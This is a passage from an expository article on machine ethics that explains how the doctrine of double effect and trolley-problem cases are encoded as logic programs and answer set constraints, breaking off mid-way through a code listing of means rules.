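# Intentions, side effects and prohibited means in logic programs for machine ethics

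## Intended harm, side effects and the basics of logic programs

The principle of double effect is a rule in moral philosophy for acts that have both a good and a bad effect. It sometimes permits such an act, provided that the agent does not intend the bad effect, the bad effect is not a means to the good one, and the good is large enough. The rule developed in Catholic moral theology, and secular philosophers have debated it since the 1960s. Since about 2007, researchers in machine ethics, the field that works on machines able to act ethically, have tried to write it as a computer program. Many test their programs on stories about a runaway trolley.

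In the switch case, a trolley is heading for five workmen. A bystander can throw a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track beside a man heavy enough to stop the trolley, and can save the five only by pushing him off. Both actions kill one person and save five, yet most people would allow the bystander to throw the switch but not to push the man. In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) wrote that everyone she had asked about the footbridge case thought pushing the man impermissible.

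Thomson also described a loop case, in which the side track curves back to the five. A trolley diverted onto it would still reach them if the man on the side track were not heavy enough to stop it. His body stops the trolley, as the body of the man on the footbridge would, although the bystander only throws a switch. Thomson thought the bystander may throw it. She granted that some people feel more discomfort here than in the plain switch case, but she could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference. Her view makes it harder to explain the footbridge verdict by saying that the push uses a man to save others, because diverting the trolley in the loop case also uses a man this way.

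### The principle of double effect

The starting point is an article in Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century *Summa Theologica*, *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, which argues that a single act may have one effect that the agent intends and another that is "beside the intention". A man who kills an attacker may intend only to save his own life, in which case the attacker's death is outside his intention. But Aquinas held that using more violence than the defence needs is unlawful, however good the intention.

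Aquinas did not give a list of conditions. The journal Health Care Ethics USA credits the explicit list to a later Jesuit theologian, Joannes Gury. A common modern wording is Joseph Mangan's, from 1949, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reprints. In slightly plainer language, Mangan allowed an act with a good and a bad effect only if it meets four conditions together:

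1. Nature of the act: the act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. Intention: the agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. Means: the bad effect does not produce the good one.
4. Proportion: the agent has a grave enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading the doctrine of double effect as a licence for any harm that the agent merely foresees. Philippa Foot (1967) gives an example in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, where merchants sell cooking oil that they know to be poisonous. They don't want anyone to die, and the deaths do nothing for their profits, but they are still murderers because earning a living is nowhere near a grave enough reason to sell the oil.

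Foot's article did much to bring the principle into secular philosophy. She published it in the year Britain legalised abortion (Edmonds, 2025, *Thought experiment 10*), and one of her questions was whether a doctor may end the life of a foetus as a side effect of saving the mother. She held that, strictly speaking, a person intends both his ends and the means he chooses to reach them. She borrowed Jeremy Bentham's phrase "oblique intention" for consequences that he foresees but that are neither ends nor means, which are now usually called side effects.

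Her own trolley story had a driver in it and no switch. The driver of a runaway tram can steer away from five men and towards one. Foot set him beside a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Suppose the man on the track finds a foothold in the tunnel wall and survives. The driver does not climb down and finish him off with a crowbar. But if the innocent man proves hard to hang, the judge has to see that he dies some other way, because the judge's plan needs a death. (Foot herself ended up preferring a different explanation of the two cases, on which the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them.)

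Proportion, one of the four conditions, does not separate the trolley cases, since each trades one life for five. Its wording still matters to a programmer. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, require the good effect to be "at least equivalent" to the bad one. Taken literally, that would let an agent turn a trolley away from one man and onto another. Mangan's "proportionately grave reason" seems to require more than equivalence.

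The means condition separates the switch case from the footbridge case. In the switch case, diverting the trolley saves the five whether or not anyone is on the side track, so the death there contributes nothing to the rescue. In the footbridge case, the trolley stops because it hits the man. The loop case resembles the footbridge case, since without the man's body the trolley would come round to the five. Read strictly, the condition therefore forbids the diversion in the loop case, which Thomson allowed. One could quibble that the collision stops the trolley and the man's death is a further event. Foot thought two events so close together could not be separated in this way, though she admitted that it is hard to say how close they must be.

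On Foot's account of intention, whoever pushes the man also fails the intention condition, because people intend their means. But an action can fail the intention condition without failing the means condition. Suppose the bystander at the switch hates the man on the side track and throws the switch to kill him. The man's death still does nothing to save the five, so the means condition is met, but the bystander intends the death. To check the means condition, a program needs to know what causes what, while for the intention condition it needs to know what the agent is trying to achieve. When the agent is a machine, it is not obvious what facts would determine this.

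The remaining condition concerns the nature of the act. Throwing a switch is harmless in itself, but pushing someone is less clear. Berreby and colleagues count pushing as neutral because, unlike theft or lying, it is wrong only when its consequences make it so. Thomson, who was defending a theory of rights and not the principle of double effect, held that shoving a person infringes one of his rights even if he comes to no harm. If that makes the shove bad in itself, it is ruled out before the means condition is considered, and the footbridge case no longer cleanly tests that condition. Thomson's handrail variant helps here. The man is leaning on a low handrail, and the bystander only has to wobble it to make him fall. Wobbling a handrail wrongs nobody in itself, yet she thought doing so in this case was just as impermissible as the shove.

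The distinction between means and side effects also applies outside trolley cases. A bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's will uses their deaths as a means. If the bomber instead hits a military target, knowing that the same number of civilians will die, their deaths are a side effect. Traditional Catholic writers treat the ban on using such harms as a means as absolute. Secular defenders of the distinction can hold the weaker view that a reason good enough to justify a harm as a side effect may not justify the same harm as a means.

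### Machine ethics and logic programming

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) defines machine ethics as the study of how machines' behavior affects their users and other machines. Most work in the field goes into designing machines that could act ethically on their own. The survey found 49 papers describing 48 such machines. Some researchers want to prevent harm as machines take over more decisions. Others hope to understand ethical theories better by implementing them, since a program requires them to make precise what an essay could leave vague.

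A machine can behave well without having ethics in its program. An autopilot lands its passengers safely because engineers designed it for safety, and its code need not include any concept of right or wrong. Following an often-cited scheme by James Moor, Tolmeijer and colleagues contrast such machines with "explicit ethical agents", which are programmed with moral premises and use them to reach decisions. A machine that applied the principle of double effect to its own choices would be an explicit ethical agent.

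A logic program is a set of if-then rules and facts from which a computer derives conclusions. It suits this work mainly because moral prohibitions tend to have exceptions. Lying is wrong, but perhaps not when a murderer asks where your friend is hiding. Classical logic handles exceptions badly because a new fact can never cancel a conclusion that already follows from the premises. In everyday reasoning it can. Berreby and colleagues give the stock example of a bird that we assume can fly until we learn that it is a penguin, and they argue that moral judgments change in the same way when we learn more about the circumstances of, say, a theft. Logic programs can directly express default rules, which hold unless something blocks them. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) lists Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's 2007 treatment of lying among the early uses. It covered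 Kant's categorical imperative and Benjamin Constant's objection to it, which is the source of the murderer example.

People can also read the rules. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) gave a customer-service chatbot a one-line rule that a response is unethical if it is an answer and it is incorrect. A company's lawyer could check that rule without knowing how to program. Someone can also trace a conclusion back to the rules and facts that produced it. Dyoub and colleagues emphasise this, arguing that for people to trust a machine, it must be able to explain its decisions as well as behave well. A trace can expose a bad premise, but somebody still has to recognise that the premise is bad.

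Researchers still use default rules alongside newer methods. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that learns by trial and reward. The agent derives its moral obligations from default rules and uses priorities when it cannot meet every obligation.

### Reading a logic program

Suppose a household robot has to cool a room on a wet day. It can open the window or run the fan. Here is what it knows:

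```
raining.
cool :- open_window.
cool :- run_fan.
wet_carpet :- open_window, raining, not awning.
```

The first line is a fact, and the others are rules. *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming* explains that the sign `:-` is read as "if". The head of a rule comes before the sign, and the body comes after it. A comma means "and". So the room is cool if the window is open, and also if the fan is running. The last line means that the carpet gets wet if the window is open, it is raining, and there is no awning.

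The word `not` in that line stands for negation as failure, which treats a statement as false when the program cannot derive it. Nothing in these four lines yields `awning`, so the program proceeds as if there were none. The line therefore works as a default rule, under which rain through an open window wets the carpet unless there turns out to be an awning. The risk is that there may be an awning nobody told the robot about. That mistake would do little harm here, but a program that treats a building as empty because it cannot derive that anyone is inside could do great damage. Programmers can guard against this with a stricter negation, usually written as a minus sign. The condition `-occupied` holds only if the program can derive that the building is unoccupied.

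The robot still has to choose. Two more rules give it the two candidate actions:

```
open_window :- not run_fan.
run_fan :- not open_window.
```

These rules are circular, and deliberately so. If the robot does not run the fan it opens the window, and if it does not open the window it runs the fan. The facts favour neither, so the program supports two complete and self-consistent sets of conclusions:

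- {raining, open_window, cool, wet_carpet}
- {raining, run_fan, cool}

Each is an answer set, also known as a stable model. Answer set programming (ASP) is the style of logic programming that works by computing such sets. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) describes loops of this kind as a way to generate multiple possible worlds. For a machine choosing between actions, each world is a course of action and its consequences.

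To test whether a set of statements is an answer set, we first delete every rule that has `not` in front of a statement in the set. We then remove the `not` conditions from the remaining rules, since the set satisfies them. The set is an answer set if and only if the statements we can derive from the resulting rules are exactly those in the set.

For the guess {raining, run_fan, cool}, the test deletes the rule for opening the window, because that rule contains `not run_fan` and the fan is in the guess. The rule for the fan loses its condition and becomes a fact. The remaining program derives that it is raining, the fan is running and the room is cool, which matches the guess. In a second guess, the robot does both things, the room is cool and the carpet is wet. The test then deletes both action rules, and the guess fails because the program derives only `raining`.

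Suppose now that the owner will not put up with a wet carpet. The programmer adds a rule with no head:

```
:- wet_carpet.
```

This is an integrity constraint, a rule that derives nothing new but discards any answer set in which a stated combination of facts holds. Here it discards the answer set with the open window, so the robot runs the fan. If someone later adds the fact `awning.`, the program can no longer conclude that the carpet gets wet, and opening the window becomes acceptable again without any change to the rules.

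### Abducibles and fluents

The pair of circular rules makes the robot do exactly one of two things. Often a programmer would rather let the program try any combination of actions, and usually does this with abducibles, which are statements the program may assume. No rule may have an abducible as its head, so the program can never derive one. The name comes from abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to something that would explain it. *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023) gives an example in which someone fails to arrive on time and the program explains this by assuming an accident. A set of abducibles explains an observation if the program together with those assumptions yields the observation and remains consistent. With a goal in place of the observation and actions in place of the causes, the same procedure finds ways of reaching the goal.

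To apply this to the robot, the programmer drops the two circular rules and declares `open_window` and `run_fan` abducible. Each can now be true or false independently, which gives four answer sets. The programmer keeps the constraint against a wet carpet and adds `:- not cool.`, which discards any answer set in which the room stays warm. With no awning, the program gives the following result.

| The program assumes | It then derives | Constraint that discards the answer set |
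|---|---|---|
| neither action | nothing further | `:- not cool.` |
| `open_window` | `cool`, `wet_carpet` | `:- wet_carpet.` |
| `run_fan` | `cool` | none |
| both actions | `cool`, `wet_carpet` | `:- wet_carpet.` |

Each abducible, an assumption the program may make, doubles the number of possible combinations, so ten independent actions would give 1,024 combinations before any constraint applies. *Improving Adherence to Heart Failure Management Guidelines via Abductive Reasoning* (2017) warns of this exponential growth in programs with abducibles that are irrelevant to the question. Its remedy is to have the computer work backwards from the question and consider only the assumptions that matter to the answer.

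So far the example has no time in it. The carpet is wet or it isn't. But a carpet that is dry now may be wet in a minute, and to describe that a program needs fluents, which are facts that can change over time. "The carpet is dry" is a fluent, and so is "this person is alive". The program attaches a time to each one:

```
holds(dry_carpet, 0).
holds(F, T+1) :- holds(F, T), not clipped(F, T).
```

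Capital letters are variables, so the second line covers every fluent F and every time T. It is a simplified form of a rule that Berreby and colleagues use, and they call a fluent "clipped" when an event has just ended it. Under this rule, whatever is true now will be true at the next moment unless something ends it. The rule again relies on negation as failure. If the robot runs the fan at time 0, the program finds no event that ends the dryness of the carpet, so the carpet is still dry at time 1. If the robot opens the window in the rain, another rule clips the fluent and the dryness does not carry over. Without the general rule, the programmer would have to list everything that each action leaves unchanged, for example that running a fan does not wet carpets or move furniture.

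The constraint against a wet carpet is too broad for double effect, though. Suppose the robot could also cool the room by hosing down the carpet and letting the water evaporate. The wet carpet would then be its means, whereas with the open window it is only a side effect. The line `:- wet_carpet.` rules out both plans because it applies whenever the carpet ends up wet. A constraint that rules out the hose but allows the window must apply only when the wet carpet serves to cool the room, and the program needs a way to determine when it does.

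## Writing prohibited means as constraints on an agent's choices

One way to tell the hose from the open window is by how the household robot plans. If it hoses down the carpet, it has searched for a way to cool the room and found a plan that includes wetting the carpet. If it opens the window, it predicts the wet carpet only when it works out what else will happen. In *Computational Logic and Human Thinking*, the computer scientist Robert Kowalski (2010) describes agents that plan this way and uses them to model the principle of double effect.

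### Goals, beliefs and prohibitions

Kowalski's agents have goals as well as beliefs, and their beliefs take the form of logic programs. Some of the goals are standing ones, which he calls maintenance goals, such as getting help whenever there is an emergency. Suppose a passenger on the London Underground sees smoke. She believes that smoke means fire and that a fire is an emergency, so she reasons forward to the conclusion that there is an emergency. Given her maintenance goal, she now has the goal of getting help. She reasons backward from this goal to alerting the driver, and from that to pressing the alarm button, which she can do directly. Before acting, she can also reason forward from pressing the button to its consequences, which include a £50 penalty if she uses the alarm improperly.

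Backward reasoning from a goal through subgoals to an action records what the agent is trying to do. Any other consequences the agent derives by reasoning forward from the action are side effects. This fits Foot's account of intention, which covers means as well as ends. Kowalski points out that decision theory, which ranks actions by the value and likelihood of their outcomes, takes no account of why an agent is considering an action. Classical planning programs in AI track the goal but commonly ignore unintended consequences. An agent that reasons in both directions can track its goal and identify unintended consequences.

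Kowalski treats a prohibition as a maintenance goal whose conclusion is "false", as in "if you steal then false". Such a statement is true only if its condition is false, so the only way to keep this one true is not to steal. The headless rule `:- wet_carpet.` in the robot's program works the same way. Databases also use such constraints to reject bad entries. If a family database has a constraint that nobody is their own ancestor, and it already lists Adam as the father of Enoch's father, it will reject an entry that makes Enoch the father of Adam. In an agent, the constraint rules out a candidate action, and the agent drops it without weighing the good it would have done.

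### A prohibition on the footbridge

In Kowalski's trolley example, Mary is aboard a runaway train and can press a button that diverts it onto a side track, where one person is standing. Bob is on a footbridge next to John, who is heavy. Both have the goal of responding when a train endangers people, and their beliefs allow them either to ignore the danger or to save the people. Reasoning backward, Bob arrives at this plan:

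1. Save the five people from the train.
2. To do that, stop the train.
3. To do that, place a heavy object in front of it.
4. To do that, throw John in front of it.

Mary's plan is shorter. She can save the five by diverting the train, and she can divert the train by pressing the button. (Kowalski admits to ignoring the possibility that John might jump.)

Both agents can now reason forward from their plans. Mary concludes that the person on the side track will die unless someone saves him. She judges one death better than five and presses the button. If she has no time to think that far ahead, she may press it anyway. Kowalski considers her justified in either case, because her intentions are good and the benefits outweigh any bad side effects.

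Bob also believes that an agent who throws a person in front of a train kills that person. He may have a constraint against killing anyone who is not threatening another person's life. If so, his plan to throw John leads to "false", and he abandons it and is left with the option of ignoring the danger. If he has no such constraint, he may well throw John. Kowalski thinks we could still condemn him for it, since an agent without that constraint might do a great deal of harm on other occasions.

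Tom Blackson works through the same derivation for an imaginary "public safety machine" in his lecture *Philosophy, Computing, and Artificial Intelligence*. He adds that someone has to know what is wrong before they can write the prohibition, which he considers more a problem for philosophy than for engineering.

Kowalski writes that Bob would be killing John as a means to his end, but the constraint does not check whether a killing is a means. None of the four steps in Bob's plan is "kill John". Bob derives the killing by reasoning forward from the throw, just as Mary derives the death on the side track by reasoning forward from the button. The constraint stops Bob and not Mary because Kowalski's definition of killing in this example covers only throwing people in front of trains. He concedes that the definition is an oversimplification which "conveniently applies to Bob, but not to Mary".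 On a more realistic definition, where killing someone means doing anything that causes their death, the constraint might stop them both.

Kowalski's solution is to count an action as killing only if it initiates the death directly, in a single step of inference. He prefers this partly because an agent in a hurry can check it. But a harm can be direct without being a means. A bomb dropped on a military target kills the civilians beside it as directly as a bomb dropped to terrorise them. Kowalski's constraint would forbid both, although he introduces double effect as a principle that can permit the attack on the military target. The constraint also misses Thomson's handrail case. Wobbling the handrail puts an extra step between the action and the death, so it would not count as killing, yet Thomson thought it no better than a shove.

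An agent of this kind could follow the doctrine of double effect more closely if its constraint applied to the plan itself and rejected any plan with a harm among its subgoals. But Bob's plan contains only the step of placing a heavy object in front of a train, so the constraint would not reject it unless someone decided that John's death is close enough to that step to count as part of it. Foot had already encountered this difficulty.

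Constraints also give no guidance to an agent that has already broken one. Kowalski illustrates this with a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and if he goes he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. Suppose he doesn't go. If a programmer writes all of this as constraints, Jones's staying at home contradicts his duty to go, and the program derives "false" before it can apply the sensible advice not to announce a visit. Kowalski suggests treating violations like exceptions to a default rule, so that the duty to go applies unless Jones is irresponsible, and a separate rule covers him if he is. An agent in a trolley case can usually avoid the problem by doing nothing. If doing nothing also broke a constraint, the program would have no answer set and could not recommend anything.

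### The switch and footbridge programs

On trolley cases, Kowalski refers to Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, who had programs running by 2007. *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, which they later extended, describes these programs. The programs run in ACORDA, a system for what its developers call prospective logic programming. An ACORDA program assumes each available action in turn, derives what would happen, and chooses among the resulting futures.

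The actions are abducibles, and in the switch case there are two of them, `watching` and `throwing_switch`. The program must assume exactly one. Slightly simplified, and in the notation of the household robot, the rest of the program reads:

```
on_side(john).
human(john).
end(die(5)) :- watching.
turn_side :- throwing_switch.
kill(1) :- turn_side, on_side(X), human(X).
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) :- turn_side, kill(N).
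```

If the program assumes `watching`, it derives an ending in which five people die. If it assumes `throwing_switch`, the trolley turns onto the side track and kills one person, since John is there and is human. The last rule derives an ending in which the five survive and one person dies. The label `ni_kill` marks the killing as not intentional.

In the footbridge program the agent can again watch, or it can shove whatever is standing nearby:

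```
on_track(X) :- shove(X).
stop_train(X) :- on_track(X), heavy(X).
kill(1) :- on_track(X), human(X).
kill(0) :- on_track(X), inanimate_object(X).
end(save_men, i_kill(N)) :- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) :- inanimate_object(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).
```

If John is nearby and the agent shoves him, he lands on the track. He is heavy, so he stops the trolley, and he is human, so one person dies. The program then derives the ending `end(save_men, i_kill(1))`, in which the five survive through an intentional killing. Two further lines express the prohibition:

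```
intentional_killing :- end(save_men, i_kill(N)).
:- intentional_killing.
```

The constraint discards the answer set in which the agent shoves John. Only watching is left, so the program watches.

Pereira and Saptawijaya also tried placing a rock beside John, heavy enough to stop the trolley. Shoving the rock leads to `end(save_men, ni_kill(0))`, which the constraint allows. The program then chooses between watching and shoving the rock by preferring fewer deaths. Watching leads to five deaths and shoving the rock leads to none, so the program selects shoving the rock. In the switch case, both options pass the constraint, and the same preference favours the switch because it leads to one death instead of five.

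The constraint enforces the means condition, and the preference enforces proportion. In *Moral Decision Making with ACORDA*, Pereira and Saptawijaya let the number of people on the side track vary. Their preference eliminates watching if fewer people would die on the side track than on the main one, and otherwise it eliminates throwing the switch. With five people on the main track, the program diverts the trolley if there are four on the side track and watches if there are five. This is stricter than the proportion condition of Berreby and colleagues, which would allow diverting the trolley when the number of deaths is equal.

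The program applies the constraint before the preference, so the number of lives at stake cannot affect the ban. Even if the trolley were heading for a thousand people, the program would discard the plan to shove John before counting lives. Traditional Catholic writers also treat the ban as absolute. A programmer who held the weaker secular view would have to move the ban from the constraints to the preferences, where enough lives could outweigh it.

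### Results for the six cases

Besides the switch and footbridge cases, Pereira and Saptawijaya programmed four others from research on moral judgment. In their version of the loop case, the man's body slows the trolley and gives the five time to escape. In the man-in-front case, a heavy object on the side track slows the trolley, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. In the last two cases, a man is on a footbridge and an agent is at a switch. In the drop-man case, the switch drops the man into the trolley's path and his body stops it. In the collapse-bridge case, the switch brings down the bridge with the man on it, and the bridge stops the trolley.

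The table gives the results for these cases and for the variants with a rock.

| Case | Options left after the constraint | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | watch; throw the switch | throw the switch |
| Footbridge, with a man and a rock nearby | watch; shove the rock | shove the rock |
| Footbridge, with either a man or a rock nearby | watch; shove the rock, if there is one | watch if it is a man; shove if it is a rock |
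| Two loops, with a man on the left and a rock on the right | watch; divert to the right | divert to the right |
| One loop, with either a man or a rock on it | watch; divert, if it is a rock | watch if it is a man; divert if it is a rock |
| Man in front | watch; throw the switch | throw the switch |
| Drop man | watch | watch |
| Collapse bridge | watch; throw the switch | throw the switch |

These choices agree with the verdicts most people gave in the studies Pereira and Saptawijaya cite. But the agreement is weak evidence for the programs, because the programmers knew the verdicts when they wrote the rules.

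In the last two rows, the agent throws a switch, and a man falls from a bridge and dies. The program forbids this in the drop-man case because the man's body stops the trolley, but permits it in the collapse-bridge case because the bridge stops the trolley. The programs therefore prohibit more than pushing someone.

The variant with either a man or a rock on the footbridge needed special treatment. A pair of circular rules, like the robot's rules for the window and the fan, leaves open which of the two is there, so some answer sets describe a situation with only a man nearby and others a situation with only a rock. The ordinary preference for fewer deaths applies across all of these answer sets. It would eliminate those in which the agent is beside the man and only watches, because shoving the rock saves everyone, even though there is no rock in that situation to shove. Pereira and Saptawijaya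 replaced the preference with a rule that discards any answer set in which a rock is nearby and the five die. This gives the right result, but the rule is of no use in a case without a rock.

### Triple effect and the man on the loop

In the loop case, the double-effect program rules out diverting the trolley onto the man. Thomson thought the bystander may divert it, and Pereira and Saptawijaya cite the philosopher Michael Otsuka for the claim that most moral philosophers agree with her. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to explain how diverting it could be permissible. The doctrine distinguishes doing something in order that an effect occurs from doing it because the effect will occur. Only the first necessarily involves intending the effect.

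*The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao 2008) describes Kamm's example of a party. The hosts want to have fun, but they know there will be a big mess, and they wouldn't hold the party if they had to clean up alone. They expect their guests to feel indebted and help. They hold the party partly because the guests will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel indebted.

Kamm treats the loop case likewise. The trolley is heading straight for the five, and the bystander turns it to remove that threat. The loop leads back to the five, but the man's body will stop the trolley before it reaches them. So the bystander turns the trolley because it will hit the man, and not in order to hit him. Alexander Pruss's *Reducing Triple Effect to Double Effect* (2020) puts the general idea in terms of defeaters, considerations that cancel a reason for acting. The mess is a defeater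 for the party, and the guests' help defeats that defeater. According to Kamm's principle, a bad effect may sometimes defeat a defeater in this way without the person intending it.

Whether the loop case resembles the party is disputed. Liao argues that Kamm's distinction does not seem to apply to the loop case even if it is sound, and he doubts that the distinction matters morally. The cases differ in at least one way. The party is fun whoever cleans up afterwards, but turning a trolley onto a track that leads back to the same five people does them no good unless something stops the trolley before it reaches them.

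A defender of Kamm might reply that the trolley's return counts as a separate problem. Pruss (2022) notes that even the mess never threatens the plan for the party, because the host knows all along that it will get cleaned up. Perhaps a fact is a defeater if, taken on its own, it would seem to make the plan unreasonable. The trolley's route back to the five could then plausibly count as a defeater too.

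To program triple effect, Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote a third version of the loop case, in which the side track may be empty. If it is, an agent who throws the switch can also shove a heavy man onto the track. The program gives the two ways of saving the five different endings, which in simplified form are:

```
end(save_men, standing_hitting) :- turn_side, man_on_sidetrack.
end(save_men, placing_hitting) :- turn_side, shoving.
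intentional_killing :- end(save_men, placing_hitting).
```

When a man is already standing on the loop, the program throws the switch. When the loop is empty, throwing the switch alone does not save the five, because the trolley comes back around and kills them. Shoving a man onto the loop as well would save them, but the constraint rules out that plan, so the program does not intervene.

Pereira and Saptawijaya explain the difference through a feature of ACORDA called inspection, which checks whether a statement holds given the actions already assumed, without assuming any more. If a man is already on the loop, inspection alone finds an obstacle there. An empty loop will have an obstacle only if the agent takes a further action to create one, and they interpret that action as showing that the agent intends the trolley to hit the man.

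A further action like this is good evidence of what an agent is aiming at, since it is hard to see why else anyone would shove a man onto that track. The lack of one proves much less, because pushing the man off the footbridge takes only one action and triple effect forbids that too. If two bystanders throw the same switch in the same loop case, one in order to hit the man and the other only because the trolley will hit him, Kamm's distinction is supposed to separate them. The program has no information about their reasons and would permit both. It detects whether the agent put the man on the track, which often coincides with Kamm's distinction but is not the same thing.

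### Who decides which killings are intentional?

Berreby and colleagues object that the programmer specifies which killings are intentional in these programs. The programmer writes the label `i_kill` into a rule, but nothing in the program explains what makes a killing intentional. The programmer also states how actions lead to outcomes, which Berreby and colleagues want the program to infer. They argue that every new case therefore needs its own program, even when it shares most of its features with an old one, and that the same expression could stand for different stories in different programs. In their view, the approach falls short of the general framework that Pereira and Saptawijaya were aiming for.

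This is clearly right about the switch program, where the last rule attaches `ni_kill` to any death that results from turning the trolley. It is less fair to the programs for the other five cases. Under double effect, these all use essentially the same two rules, which derive `i_kill` if the thing that stops or slows the trolley is human and `ni_kill` if it is inanimate. The programmer still chose those rules, but they amount to a crude theory of means, on which a killing is intentional when a human body stops or slows the trolley. This theory distinguishes the drop-man case from the collapse-bridge case without a special label for either.

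The rule doesn't work for many other cases. Suppose a stuntman in armour stops the trolley and walks away unhurt, but the collision kills a passer-by. A human being has stopped the trolley and one person has died, so the rule would label the death intentional, although the death did nothing to save the five. This happens because `kill(1)` records how many people die but not who they are. The rule also doesn't apply to Foot's judge, who has an innocent man executed to satisfy a mob. The judge uses a death as a means, but his case involves no trolley, so a programmer would have to write new rules for it.

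The verdict also depends on which facts the programmer includes. The man-in-front program records only that the man, Jack, is human and is in front of the rock. If someone added that Jack is heavy and on the side track, both of which could easily be true, the program would infer that he too slows the trolley. It would then derive `i_kill` alongside `ni_kill`, and the constraint would forbid throwing the switch.

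To be fair to Pereira and Saptawijaya, they called their work a preliminary attempt and acknowledged that they modelled each case separately. Their longer-term aim was a toolkit for codifying "arbitrarily chosen moral rules". Such a toolkit may not need to determine what counts as intentional, since that could be part of the moral rule the user chooses. A written label at least makes the choice visible, and someone who disagrees with the verdict on the loop case can find the line responsible and change it. The constraint and the preference for fewer deaths also carry over from one case to another, apart from exceptions like the rule about the rock.

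But a toolkit should let its user change the moral rule without having to describe the case again, and the triple-effect program doesn't. The change from double to triple effect should affect only the definition of `intentional_killing`, but it also required new endings, `standing_hitting` and `placing_hitting`, in the description of the loop case. If a user put the double-effect definition back into that program, the program would search for the label `i_kill` and not find it. The constraint would then allow the agent to shove a man onto the loop, which double effect forbids.

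Pereira and Saptawijaya later checked instead whether the goal would still be reached without the harm. Berreby and colleagues propose to keep moral terms out of the description of the world and put the ethical rules in a separate layer. The program then has to infer whether a death helped to save the five, which requires an account of what causes what.

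## Deriving means and side effects from the chain of causes

Berreby and colleagues describe the trolley case in neutral terms, specifying only where the train is, where the people are and what happens when the train reaches them. The program uses this description to derive who lives and who dies after each action.

*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) gives further reasons for a neutral description. Some programs list the death of the man on the side track as a direct effect of throwing the switch. This makes throwing the switch bad in itself, as if the bystander had shot him, so the condition on the nature of the act would rule it out. Other programs compare the world before and after an action and attribute every difference to the agent. If a hitman shot one of the people on the tracks before the trolley turned, such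 a program would attribute that death to the bystander.

### The trolley case in the event calculus

The description uses the event calculus, a set of rules for deriving what is true over time from which events occur and what they change. Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced it in 1986, and the rule that kept the household robot's carpet dry from one moment to the next belongs to it. Every event has preconditions, which are fluents that must hold before it can occur, and effects, which are fluents it makes true or false. An action also needs an agent to perform it. Berreby and colleagues add automatic events, which occur as soon as their preconditions hold, unless another event takes priority. A crash is one of these. In the notation of the earlier programs, the main lines are:

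```
precondition(on(train, B), crash(G, B)).
precondition(on(G, B), crash(G, B)).
effect(crash(G, B), neg(alive(G))).
effect(crash(G, B), neg(on(train, B))).
effect(push(G, B), on(G, B)).
effect(switch, neg(on(train, main(0)))).
effect(switch, on(train, side(0))).
```

`G` stands for a group of people, `B` for a section of track, and `neg` marks a fluent that the event makes false. A crash requires the train and a group of people to be on the same section. It kills the people and stops the train. Pushing someone only puts him on the track, and throwing the switch only moves the train.

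Another automatic event, `run`, moves the train forward by one section. When a crash and a run are both possible, the crash takes priority. Five workmen are on section 4 of the main track, one man is on section 3 of the side track, and another is on the footbridge. The agent can throw the switch or push the man off the footbridge onto section 2 of the main track, so a single description covers both the switch and footbridge cases.

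### Causing and preventing

The program traces causes through the links between events and fluents:

```
consequence(Event, Fluent) :- effect(Event, Fluent),
                              occurs(Event, Time), holds(Fluent, Time+1).
consequence(Fluent, Event) :- precondition(Fluent, Event),
                              holds(Fluent, Time), occurs(Event, Time).
consequence(X, Z) :- consequence(X, Y), consequence(Y, Z).
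```

If an event occurs and a fluent among its effects then holds, the fluent is a consequence of the event. If a fluent is a precondition of an event and holds when the event occurs, the event is a consequence of the fluent. The last line joins these links into chains. Berreby and colleagues also count everything that holds or occurs as a consequence of itself, which simplifies some of their definitions but causes problems.

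They considered a simpler definition, which goes back to David Hume, on which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. They object to it with an example. Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it, while Billy stands by with a second rock that he would have thrown if she hadn't. The bottle would have shattered either way, so on the simpler definition Suzy's throw did not cause it to shatter, which is plainly wrong. On their own definition, her throw did cause it, because the throw happened and had that effect, regardless of what Billy would have done.

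Prevention needs a separate definition, because a prevented event never occurs and so has no place in a chain of actual events. For Berreby and colleagues, one event prevents another if three things are true:

1. It ends a fluent that the other event needs, or that an earlier step towards the other event needs.
2. All the other preconditions of that event hold.
3. That event never occurs.

To check the first of these, the program uses another set of links, which record what could lead to what, whether or not it happens. A train on section 2 could run to section 3, then to section 4, and hit the five workmen there. Anything that stops the train on section 2 breaks this chain. The requirement about other preconditions is needed because an event that was never going to happen cannot be prevented. For example, a driver who brakes on an empty road does not prevent a collision.

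### The four means rules

The ethical layer needs to know which events are good and which are bad. Berreby and colleagues treat rights as fluents. An event is undesirable if it ends a right, such as someone's being alive, and desirable if it brings one about. A bad effect can therefore consist in causing an undesirable event or in preventing a desirable one, and a good effect can likewise take two forms. This gives four ways of reaching a good effect through a bad one, and a rule for each. Leaving out the time and the condition that the action occurs, they read:

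```
% A harm causes a good event.
impermissible(A) :- consequence(A, E1), consequence(E1, E2),
                    undesirable(E1), desirable(E2).
% A harm prevents another harm.
impermissible(A) :- consequence(A, E1), prevents(E1, E2),
                    undesirable(E1), undesirable(E2).
% Preventing a good event prevents a harm.
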